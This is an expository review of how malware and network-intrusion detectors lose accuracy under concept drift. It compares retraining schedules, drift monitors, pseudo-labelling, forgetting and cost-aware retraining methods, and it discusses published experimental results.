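# Online learning under concept drift in security data: retraining, pseudo-label feedback loops and forgetting

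## Why does a fixed detector lose accuracy over time?

Security companies and network operators use machine learning models, called detectors, to tell malicious network flows, files and apps from benign ones. A detector learns from labelled past examples, then classifies a stream of data that arrive in time order and need a verdict before anyone knows the right answer. Software and traffic change, and attackers deliberately change their methods, so a detector that nobody updates gets worse. Updating it is difficult because almost everything in the stream arrives without a label. The operator can pay analysts to label a few samples, wait for labels that come late, or train the detector on its own predictions. Any of these updates may also make the detector worse at catching attacks it used to recognise.

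### What a detector receives and returns

Software first converts each item into a list of numbers, called its features. In network monitoring, the item is usually a flow, which summarizes the traffic between two endpoints with measurements such as size and latency. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adds features computed from the graph of which machines connect to which, where a port scan has a distinctive shape. For Windows programs, researchers often use a feature format called EMBER. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version, which has 2,568 numbers per file covering the file's size, the randomness of its bytes, its header fields, its digital signature and any suspicious strings. Many studies of Android malware use the features of Drebin, a detector from 2014. Each Drebin feature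 is a one or a zero that records whether an app contains a given element, such as a permission, a web address or a call to a particular operating system function.

The detector uses the feature vector x to compute a score f(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the sample is malicious. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026), the detector flags the sample if f(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms.

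True labels have to come from a source other than the detector, such as an analyst or a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a file and records what it does. Researchers who need millions of labels mostly rely on VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. These verdicts take time to settle. Joyce and colleagues fetched the results for each file within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, labelled it malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and discarded the cases in between. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first. Training on the first day's verdicts would have taught a detector that those files were harmless. Long sandbox queues and a shortage of analysts also delay labels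 in live use, according to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025).

### Concept drift

X denotes the features of a sample and Y its true label. Training fits the detector to the joint distribution P(X,Y) of the period the training data comes from. Concept drift is a change in P(X,Y) over time. P(X,Y) equals both P(X) · P(Y|X) and P(Y) · P(X|Y), so drift can come from a change in any of these factors.

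*A change in P(X)* alters how often different feature vectors appear. For example, when a new Android version adds functions and harmless apps start to call them, the detector has to classify combinations of features that were rare or absent in its training data. It makes errors because it has to extrapolate, even if the old combinations are as likely to be malicious as before.

*A change in P(Y)* means that attacks become more or less common. Minnei and colleagues note that the proportion of malware in the EMBER collection of Windows files differs from month to month. If malware looks the same as before, the detector catches the same fraction of it, but the proportion of correct alarms rises or falls.

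*A change in P(Y|X)* means that the same feature vector now has a different probability of being malicious. For example, malware authors may disguise their programs until the features match those of ordinary apps. A vector that once belonged almost only to benign apps then often belongs to malware, so the rule the detector learned is wrong for it.

These changes overlap. If attacks become more common while each class keeps its appearance, Bayes' rule implies that P(X) and P(Y|X) change as well. Alam and colleagues add that the effects can rarely be separated in a finite sample, so security researchers tend to call all of them concept drift. Michel and colleagues instead reserve that term for changes in the behaviours themselves, and use "data drift" when only the frequencies change. The distinction matters in practice because P(Y|X) can change while P(X) stays the same, and a monitor that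 checks only the inputs will miss that change.

Unlike most other data, security data also drift in response to the detector. Michel and colleagues observe that attackers adopt new tools as they appear and change their tactics because defenders track them. Legitimate traffic changes at the same time, so both classes drift.

### Ways of updating

Operators have three basic ways to update a detector. They can retrain it from scratch at fixed intervals, using either all the data collected so far or only a recent window. They can fine-tune it, which means training the current model further on new data and usually takes less computation. Or they can use online learning, which updates the model after each sample or small batch. The choice depends partly on the type of model. In their monthly updates, Alam and colleagues retrain tree-based models from scratch but fine-tune neural networks.

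Each of these methods needs labels. When true labels are missing, an operator can use pseudo-labels, which are the detector's own predictions treated as true, but the detector may then be trained on its own mistakes. Training on new data can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model performs worse on earlier data, including old attacks that may return.

### Measuring errors when attacks are rare

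Four counts describe a detector's results: true positives (TP, attacks flagged), false negatives (FN, attacks missed), false positives (FP, benign samples flagged) and true negatives (TN, benign samples passed). The usual measures follow from them:

- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign samples flagged
- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of attacks missed
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct
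- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks caught
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. A detector that flags everything when attacks are rare therefore gets a low F1. Accuracy, however, can be high even for a detector that finds no attacks. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 flows are attacks, a detector that flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time.

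Suppose that a detector catches all 1,000 attacks and flags only 1% of the 999,000 benign flows. Analysts then receive 10,990 alarms, of which 9,990 are false, so precision is 9.1% and F1 is 0.17. To make even half of the alarms correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. On a test set with 500,000 attacks and 500,000 benign flows, the same detector would have a precision of 99%, because it would raise 5,000 false alarms and 500,000 correct ones. An F1 score therefore means little without the share of attacks in the test data, though the false positive and false negative rates do not depend on that share.

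### Training on the past, testing on the future

For years, many malware studies tested their detectors by k-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the data, divides them into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Shuffling lets a detector train on malware from 2016 before it is tested on samples from 2014. It also puts members of nearly every malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code and behaviour) in both the training and test data, whereas a deployed detector cannot train on families that do not exist yet.

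*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets three rules for a fair test. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. Within each test period, benign and malicious samples must come from the same dates, since a detector could otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones by the functions they call. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in the wild, which the paper estimates at about 10% for Android.

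They then retested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. In ten-fold cross-validation with 10% malware, Drebin reached an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid, which models the sequence of function calls in an app, reached 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide nearly all of this decay. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, the time-ordered F1 scores were 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. These scores are little evidence that the detectors still work, because flagging every app in such data would give an F1 of 0.95 (precision 0.9, recall 1).

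To compare detectors over a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months,

AUT = 1/(N−1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N−1.

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the performance curve, and a detector that stays perfect scores 1. By this measure, a neural network that used Drebin's features did best over the two test years, with 0.64 against Drebin's 0.58, although Drebin led in the first few months. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on 259,230 apps, about twice as many, with 2014 for training and 2015 to 2018 for testing. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 in cross-validation to 0.47 in time order, and the neural network's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. This confirmed that shuffled tests greatly overstate how well these detectors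 would do in service. Drebin now came out ahead of the neural network, so a lead over two years is weak evidence of a lead over the next two.

### How far detectors have decayed on recent data

Those apps are now old. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled a newer and much longer record: 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (2015 is missing), with 1,380 malware families. They trained four common kinds of model on 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each of those years as a test without much drift, and then ran the unchanged models on every later year. The results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, were:

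| Test data | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from missed malware. False alarms became slightly rarer, which Haque and colleagues attribute to the steadier behaviour of benign apps. Alam and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry on two other Android datasets, where models' average confidence was lower for malware than for benign apps. An operator can easily overlook this kind of decline, because missed malware doesn't prompt the complaints from users and analysts that a rise in false alarms would bring within days.

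The miss rate is stronger evidence than the F1 column because it does not depend on the share of malware in the data. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, far from the 10% malware in the *TESSERACT* rules, but they could not find enough malware for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025. They report the sharpest drops in F1 from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024. The smaller share of malware would have lowered F1 in 2017 and 2024 even if the detector had made errors at the same rates as before. Another weakness is that the researchers built the list of features from apps of all years, which nobody could have done in 2014.

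Over short periods the loss can be small. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on one year of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign files, it still caught 94.48% of the malware. It did worse on 75 families that were absent from the training data, where the area under the precision–recall curve (a summary over all thresholds, with 1 being perfect) was 0.90, against more than 0.99 on the full test set. Part of that gap comes from rarity, since the new families made up less than 1% of their test set, while malware made up half of the full one. The score was only 0.57 on malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. Rarity cannot explain why this score was lower than the one for new families, because these files made up a larger share of their test set, about 2%. A few weeks of ordinary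 change thus did little harm to this detector, and its main weakness was malware that was new in kind or built to evade detection.

A fixed detector's accuracy falls unevenly and can partly recover. In the LAMDA data, F1 partly recovered between 2019 and 2022 although the models were unchanged. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a detector for npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Its accuracy declined and then partly recovered in 2024 and 2025 without any adaptation, because attackers had returned to abusing the scripts that run when a user installs a package, and the detector already had a feature for install scripts. This technique appeared in 2.9% of malicious packages in 2023 and 9.4% in 2024–2025.

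How quickly a detector loses accuracy also depends on the starting year and the dataset. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, for each consecutive pair of years from 2014 to 2018. The AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 on one dataset and from 0.85 to 0.91 on another, although both covered the same years and followed the same *TESSERACT* rules. New families steadily replaced old ones in the first dataset, while the second showed no clear trend of that kind, but the two also differed in where their apps came from and how they were labelled. A single figure for the rate of decay would therefore be misleading. Old malware also comes back, and industrial partners told Chow and colleagues that they still see samples in circulation years after these first appeared.

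To measure how much accuracy a detector loses without updates, Minnei and colleagues compared a random forest (another combination of decision trees) that they never updated with one that they retrained on all the data so far, fully labelled. They fixed the false positive rate at 1% for both. On Windows files from 2017 and 2018, the average F1 was 0.66 without retraining and 0.91 with monthly retraining. On Android apps from 2020 to mid-2022, it was 0.78 without retraining and 0.86 with quarterly retraining. The Windows gap probably overstates the effect of natural drift, because the makers of the dataset chose harder malware for 2018.

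### New features or changes in the old ones?

A fixed detector could lose accuracy because new software contains things that its feature list does not cover, or because the listed features have become more or less common or have changed their association with malware. The first problem requires new features, and often a new model that can accept them, while the second requires only retraining.

In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They used about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, a tenth of them malware, and a small neural network with 20,000 Drebin features. They trained one version on the first three months and never updated it. They retrained a second every month on the latest three months but kept the original features. They retrained a third on the same schedule and reselected the 20,000 features each time. They tested each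 retrained model on the following month.

The version that never changed got worse over time. Both retrained versions continued to perform well, with nearly identical results for seven years. In the later years, the retrained version with the old features did slightly better, perhaps because some newly selected features are useful only briefly. The result held with half or a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other types of model.

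This is surprising given how much the apps had changed. The number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and by the end of 2021 only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any recent app. Chen and colleagues checked whether the new features duplicated the ones they replaced, and found almost no correlation between them. They attribute the result to a small core of old features that still carry enough information, provided that the model relearns how to weigh them. Their example is ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files. A new strain may use an encryption library that the detector has no feature for, but if the strain also writes to the disk ten times as often as earlier strains, a detector that already counts disk writes can adjust when it is retrained.

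Results were similar for Windows files from 2017 and 2018. The unchanged detector's F1 dropped by 17% in early 2018 and stayed down, while the two retrained versions again had similar scores. This test is weaker evidence because the EMBER format compresses millions of strings into a fixed-length vector, which keeps the features stable by design.

Minnei and colleagues provide some further support by checking whether each feature was significantly associated with malware or with benign software, first in the training data and then in the next batch. Their stability score is the share of features that kept their association minus the share whose association reversed, appeared or vanished. The score's correlation with F1 was 0.72 on the Windows data and 0.58 on the Android data. They pooled detectors with different update policies, so these correlations partly reflect that fresher training data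 improve both stability and F1.

The choice of features still matters. On UGR16, a collection of network flow records, Michel and colleagues selected features for their stability over time before any training. Detectors with those features kept their accuracy better than detectors with the plain flow measurements, even without updates. Chen and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a detector that retrains every month also needs new features every month, and they assumed that every sample in the training window had a true label.

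Chen and colleagues relaxed that assumption in one further test, with DroidEvolver, an Android detector that combines five linear models and can update them after each app, normally with pseudo-labels. On apps from 2015 and 2016, its F1 stayed above 0.8 when they supplied true labels, and adding new features made almost no difference. With pseudo-labels, F1 was only about 0.6 to 0.7. They attributed the loss to self-poisoning, the growth of errors when a model trains on its own wrong predictions. New features helped only when the detector used pseudo-labels.

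## When should a detector be retrained?

In their retraining experiments, Minnei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues supplied fresh true labels every month or quarter. In live use, each update costs money because analysts have to label samples and engineers have to train and check the new model. A faulty model can also let attacks through. Operators therefore want to retrain only as often as drift requires. The simplest policy is a fixed schedule, such as the first of every month. Operators can instead run a drift monitor, which compares recent data with older data, and retrain when it raises an alarm.

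Retraining on a schedule is easy to plan and needs no tuning. But Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* that Android apps and malware do not change at a constant rate. If the interval is long, the detector can miss malware that appears and disappears between two updates. If it is short, the operator retrains even when little has changed. An alarm could avoid both problems if it went off when, and only when, retraining would help.

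### Monitoring the error rate

The most direct kind of monitor counts the detector's mistakes, which requires true labels. A standard example is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004. It has four steps:

1. After the i-th labelled sample, compute the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. Keep the values p_min and s_min from the point at which p_i + s_i was lowest.
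3. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min, issue a warning and start to store new samples.
4. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3·s_min, raise the alarm, retrain on the stored samples and start counting again.

Suppose a detector has made 50 errors on its first 1,000 labelled flows, its lowest point so far. Then p_min = 0.05, s_min = 0.0069, and the alarm threshold is 0.0707. The traffic then changes, and the error rate on new flows jumps to 15%. The warning comes after about 70 more labelled flows and the alarm after about 160, when the overall error rate has risen to only 6.4%.

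DDM reacts more slowly the longer the quiet period lasts, because the old results dilute the new ones. If the detector had processed 10,000 flows at a 5% error rate before the same jump, the alarm would take about 450 flows. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) reduces this problem by keeping only a window of recent errors. It splits the window at different points into an older and a newer part. When their error rates differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and drops the older part.

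Like accuracy, the overall error rate hides missed attacks when attacks are rare. In the earlier example with 1% false alarms, it would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1% if the detector suddenly missed every attack. Molina-Coronado and colleagues therefore monitor balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malware caught and the share of benign apps passed. They use the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up the shortfalls from one batch to the next. If A_n is the balanced accuracy in batch n and M_(n−1) is its average over all earlier batches, then

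C_n = min(0, C_(n−1) + A_n − M_(n−1)), starting from C_1 = 0,

and the alarm goes off when C_n falls below −λ, a tolerance that the operator chooses. With λ = 0.1 and balanced accuracies of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88, C falls to −0.05 in the fourth batch and −0.1075 in the fifth, which triggers the alarm.

Balanced accuracy reveals missed attacks, but its estimate is noisy when a batch contains few attacks. Noise is also a problem for ADWIN. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) tested ADWIN on payment transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. In 51 of 54 settings, false alarms used up all the permitted retrains before the drift began. Every error-based monitor also has to wait for labels, so if they take 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes at least 30 days after the change.

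### Monitoring the inputs and the scores

Other monitors work without labels, by comparing the features or the detector's scores in an old and a new window. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one number at a time. Let F_old(u) be the share of old values that are at most u, and F_new(u) the same share for the new values. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over u of |F_old(u) − F_new(u)|.

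With n old and m new values and a false alarm rate of α, the alarm goes off if

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(nm)).

The first factor is 1.36 for α = 5%. For example, the old scores might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the new scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Four of the five old scores are at most 0.4, but only one of the new scores is, so D = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is below the threshold for two samples of five, which is about 0.86, so there is no alarm. With 100 scores in each window, the threshold falls to 0.19, and the same gap would trigger an alarm.

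With 100,000 flows in each window, the threshold is only 0.006. On a busy network, almost any change is therefore statistically significant, even if it barely affects the detector, so the operator also needs a minimum size for D. Testing many features also increases the number of false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per feature, testing the 2,568 EMBER features would produce about 128 even if nothing had changed. A common remedy is to divide α by the number of features.

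The KS test can also miss a change in how features occur together. Suppose that two yes-or-no features used to have equal values in every app and now always have opposite values, while each is still "yes" half of the time. Tests on the single features find nothing. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole feature vectors. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, measure the similarity of two vectors as k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance between samples. In essence,

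MMD² = average k within the old window + average k within the new window − 2 · average k between the windows.

If both windows come from the same distribution, samples are about as similar across the windows as within them, so the result is close to zero. The test checks whether a larger value could be due to chance by mixing the samples from both windows, splitting them at random many times, and counting how often a split gives a value at least as large.

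### Irrelevant alarms and missing ones

A label-free alarm shows that P(X) has changed, but the detector may still work well. Dasari compared the first half of the transactions in the fraud data with the second half. At a significance level of 0.1%, the KS test found a shift in 190 of 428 features, when chance alone would produce fewer than one. But the model's accuracy did not consistently decline, so the change in the inputs was no reason to retrain.

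The opposite failure occurs when P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not. Suppose 10% of all apps share one feature vector in both January and February, and the detector labels them all benign. In January, 2% of these apps are malicious, so the detector misclassifies 0.2% of all apps because of them. By February, malware authors have copied the feature vector and many of the legitimate apps with it have disappeared, so 60% are malicious and the errors affect 6% of all apps. Every feature vector is still as common as before, so neither the KS test nor MMD can detect the change. Testing the scores doesn't help either, because an unchanged model gives the same score to the same vector.

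An error-based monitor would catch this change once the labels arrived, but a rise in errors does not prove that retraining will help. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes a case in which the labelled data stay the same while the samples to be classified move closer to the boundary between the classes. The model makes more errors because its task has become harder, and a new model trained on the same kind of data would make them too.

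More sensitive tests do not solve this problem. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) used several, including MMD and the KS test, to decide when to retrain intrusion detectors. Better detection of change did not lead to better decisions about replacing the model in any setting they tried. They treat an alarm only as a reason to propose an updated model, which must then be tested separately before deployment.

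### Do alarms work better than a schedule?

Dasari compared three policies under equal conditions: a fixed schedule, retraining when the recent error rate crosses a threshold, and retraining when ADWIN reports drift. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. A new model took effect only after a delay for training and deployment, during which the old one stayed in service. One set of streams came from LUFlow, a collection of network flows labelled benign or malicious. Each of these streams had 50,000 flows, with the drift starting halfway through. The accuracy after that point was:

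| Policy | Model fixed between retrains | Model also updated after every flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.844 | 0.957 |
| Error threshold | 0.758 | 0.962 |
| ADWIN | 0.712 | 0.961 |
| Never retrain | 0.287 | 0.960 |

When the model stayed fixed between retrains, the schedule did best because the alarms triggered retraining too early or too rarely. On the synthetic streams, the error threshold used 66–77% of its retrains before the drift, in response to noise. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only 30% of its retrains, because errors rose too slowly to create a sharp contrast between the two parts of its window. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule only when the data alternated between two states, and that difference was not statistically significant.

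The design favoured the schedule in one respect, because the drift always came at the midpoint, when a schedule with evenly spaced retrains still had about half of them left. The LUFlow averages also rest on only three ways of building the streams. Learning from every flow had a much larger effect than the choice of policy, and a model that did so needed no retraining (second column of the table). But those updates used the true label of every flow immediately after the prediction, and a security operator almost never has all the labels that quickly. The experiment also used a simple linear model, and Dasari cautions that neural networks may behave differently.

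Berruz Chungata and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about alarms. They tested four types of malware classifier on 20 combinations of malware families, with three label-free monitors. The first was MMD, and the second grouped the samples of consecutive batches into clusters and raised an alarm when the clusters became noticeably more or less distinct. The third used a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that contains most of the older samples, and tracked the ratio of samples outside this region to samples inside it. Retraining in response to alarms from any of the three monitors kept accuracy close to that of periodic retraining, with substantially fewer retrains. The one-class method generally did best. Molina-Coronado and colleagues likewise found that retraining when a change was detected was an efficient way to maintain the performance of existing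 Android detectors.

These results are compatible with Dasari's because the experiments held different things fixed. Dasari limited the number of retrains, so each false alarm used up an update that the detector needed later. Berruz Chungata and colleagues let the periodic policy retrain constantly and measured how many of those updates alarms could save. So alarms look useful for skipping unnecessary updates, but risky as the only trigger. A natural compromise, which Dasari suggests but did not test, is a slow schedule with extra updates after alarms.

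### A simple retraining interval

A short calculation shows what the best interval for a schedule depends on. Suppose that the cost of a detector's errors grows by a for every day that passes since its newest labelled training sample. Labels arrive L days late, so the newest sample is already L days old at the moment of an update. The extra cost t days after the update is then a(L + t) per day. If the operator retrains every T days, the average of t is T/2. Each update costs C, which adds C/T per day. The total daily cost is

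K(T) = a(L + T/2) + C/T.

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The derivative is a/2 − C/T², and setting it to zero gives

T = √(2C/a).

If an update costs 200 and the daily cost of errors rises by 1 for each day the training data ages, the best retraining interval is √400 = 20 days. With a label delay of 10 days, the total daily cost is then 30, of which 20 comes from outdated training data and 10 from updates. Retraining every 10 or 40 days would raise the total only to 35 per day, so the interval does not need to be exact. If an update costs four times as much, the best interval doubles.

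The label delay L doesn't change the best retraining interval, but it adds aL to the daily cost at any interval. In the example, this delay accounts for 10 of the total daily cost of 30. Cutting the delay from 10 days to 5 would reduce the daily cost by 5, the same saving as correcting an interval that was twice or half the best one.

The calculation is only an illustration, and several of its assumptions often fail:

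- Losses rarely grow in a straight line. The fixed detectors in the previous section lost accuracy in steps and sometimes recovered. After a sudden change the best time to retrain is as soon as enough labels exist, whatever the schedule.
- An update may not remove the accumulated loss. A new malware family may have too few labelled samples to learn from, and the new model may have forgotten older attacks.
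- Training and deployment take time. This adds to the cost in the same way as label delay, and it also limits how short the interval can be. In some of Dasari's runs an update took 520 steps while the schedule called for one every 500. Every second update was skipped, and a budget of 20 retrains shrank to about 10.
- C should include only costs that arise once per update. If analysts label the same number of samples every day regardless of the schedule, their pay has no effect on the best interval.
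- Attackers may respond to the schedule. If they know the update day, they can release new malware just after it.

The hardest quantity to obtain is a, since it depends on future drift and on the damage that missed attacks and false alarms cause.

### Methods that weigh the cost of retraining

Some methods estimate the loss from an outdated model as data arrive and compare it with the cost of an update. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis propose one called CARA, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm. It measures how often the current model misclassifies labelled samples that resemble those it now has to classify. For a new sample q, a set of labelled data D and a model M, the expected loss is

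ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) · Σ sim(q, x) · loss(M, x, y), summed over the labelled samples (x, y) in D,

where sim(q, x) is larger the closer q is to x. CARA adds this up over all new samples, once with the latest labelled data and once with the data that the model was trained on. The difference is the staleness cost. The subtraction removes errors that the model would have made from the start, so a task that was always hard does not trigger retraining.

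The operator states the cost of an update in the same unit, as the number of misclassifications that would be equally bad. CARA can then retrain when the staleness cost of a batch crosses a threshold, when the total staleness cost since the last update crosses a threshold, or at a fixed interval. It chooses the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest total cost on past data. The table gives the results of the first version on three public non-security datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs. Excess cost is the percentage by which a method's total cost differed from that of the lowest-cost sequence of decisions in hindsight.

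| Data | Measure | CARA | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | Excess cost | 8% | 286% | 157% |
| | Retrains | 2.4 | 20.0 | 11.6 |
| | Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Flight delays | Excess cost | 6% | 86% | 100% |
| | Retrains | 27.7 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| | Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Forest types | Excess cost | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| | Retrains | 16.6 | 43.2 | 26.0 |
| | Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

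CARA had a much lower total cost than the drift monitors on all three datasets. Its average accuracy was never higher than theirs, although the paper's abstract claims better accuracy. On the electricity and forest data, it lowered the total cost by retraining less and accepting more errors. The comparison also favours CARA because the total cost includes CARA's own estimate of staleness. The fixed retraining interval that CARA learned from past data did about as well as the threshold on flight delays, where its excess cost was 5%. On electricity prices its excess cost was 64%, so an interval that works well for one stream can work poorly for another.

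*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) forecasts accuracy instead. It chooses the retraining schedule that minimizes α times the number of retrains plus the sum of the error rates over all periods, where α is the cost of a retrain relative to the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. It also derives a quick check of whether to consider retraining at all. The best schedule has at most H − √(α/g) retrains, where H is the number of periods ahead and g is the largest difference in error rate between models trained on two consecutive datasets. With H = 8, g = 0.01 and α = 0.5, this limit is 0.93, which is less than one, so the operator should keep the current model for all eight periods.

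If the check doesn't settle whether to retrain, their method fits a simple regression to the accuracy of past models on later data. It uses this to predict the accuracy of the current model and future models, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It retrains if the 95th percentile of total cost, a cautious estimate, is lower with retraining than without. On the electricity data with a low retraining cost (α = 0.1), it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached an accuracy of 0.75, against 0.66 for CARA and 0.70 for ADWIN at its stricter setting. With a high retraining cost (α = 0.9), it retrained only 0.1 times on average. ADWIN retrained once in both cases because its retraining rule doesn't include cost.

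Across the range of retraining costs, the forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on the other. Some of the gains were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 for CARA on fake reviews. The datasets included no malware or network attacks. The method also works only if past patterns in accuracy continue, and a new attack technique could break them. Both studies count every error equally, whereas an operator would have to weight missed attacks and false alarms differently.

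*Concept Drift Adaptation Using Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning In Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Kharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to malware. Its detector has a large part that turns an app's features into a compact representation. This part was trained on apps from 2008 to 2010 and then fixed. Two small parts after it can still change: an adapter that corrects the representation and a head that classifies the app. For each year from 2011 to 2020, a controller chose one of five actions: do nothing (cost 0), retrain the head (0.5), retrain the adapter (1), retrain both (1.5), or reset the adapter and retrain both (2.5).

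The controller used reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that earned a high reward. The reward combined current accuracy, accuracy on a fixed set of old apps, recent improvement and a penalty for cost. The controller based each action on the current accuracy figures, four measures of drift in the inputs and its own recent actions. The table shows averages over six runs on apps executed on real devices. Balanced accuracy and F1 are averaged over time, and F1 is also averaged over the malicious and benign classes. Static features come from an app's files, and dynamic features come from its behaviour while running.

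| Policy | Static: balanced accuracy / F1 | Cost | Dynamic: balanced accuracy / F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.69 / 0.52 | 0 | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0 |
| Head every year | 0.80 / 0.69 | 5 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 5 |
| Adapter every year | 0.82 / 0.75 | 10 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 10 |
| Both every year | 0.80 / 0.75 | 15 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 15 |
| Both every second year | 0.79 / 0.68 | 7.5 | 0.61 / 0.47 | 7.5 |
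| Both after a drift alarm, otherwise head | 0.80 / 0.75 | 15 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 15 |
| Learned controller | 0.81 / 0.75 | 12 | 0.63 / 0.46 | 3.8 |

On dynamic features, the controller had the highest balanced accuracy at about half the cost of updating every second year. On static features, retraining only the adapter every year performed at least as well as the controller at a lower cost. A fixed rule also did better on dynamic features recorded in an emulator, where retraining the head every year scored 0.55 and 0.40 at a cost of 5, while the controller scored 0.53 and 0.40 at a cost of 11. Sabbah and colleagues present the controller as a consistent compromise that is not best on every measure.

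The drift alarm policy always had an update cost of 15, the same as retraining both parts in all ten years. The label-free alarm therefore went off every year and did not help decide when to update. On dynamic features, retraining both parts every year gave a lower balanced accuracy than never updating, so more retraining can make a detector worse even when every update uses true labels.

The controller's results may be optimistic. It trained for 4,096 steps, but the data contain only ten yearly decisions, so it must have gone through the same years hundreds of times. The paper doesn't describe setting aside separate years for this training, and an operator can't train on years that haven't happened yet. The method also needs a labelled set of apps for every decision, including a decision to do nothing.

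### How much old data to train on

An operator who decides to retrain must then choose between using all the data collected so far (an expanding window) and only the most recent data (a sliding window). The expanding window provides more samples and retains old attacks, but its average sample gets older with every update and training takes more computation. A short sliding window reflects current software better but may contain too few examples of rare malware. An ADWIN alarm can help set its length, since the errors left in ADWIN's window after the alarm are those made since the apparent change.

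*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) directly compares choices of training data for seven types of model, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The choices include an expanding window, the latest three years, and a random sample of all earlier years that was much smaller than the expanding window. With static features (permissions and the types of message an app can handle), the expanding window was the most accurate. It reached 0.827 on emulator data and 0.874 on data from real devices, against 0.807 and 0.860 for the latest three years.

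With dynamic features (counts of calls to the operating system), training on the latest three years gave better results on emulator data (0.634 against 0.605) and about equal results on real devices (0.688 against 0.693). Old behaviour records may therefore become misleading sooner than old permissions.

The smaller sample helps separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of older data. On static features it did about as well as the latest three years with less than half as many apps, so its wide range of years made up for its smaller size. On dynamic features the small sample was clearly worse than both larger windows, at 0.539 and 0.651.

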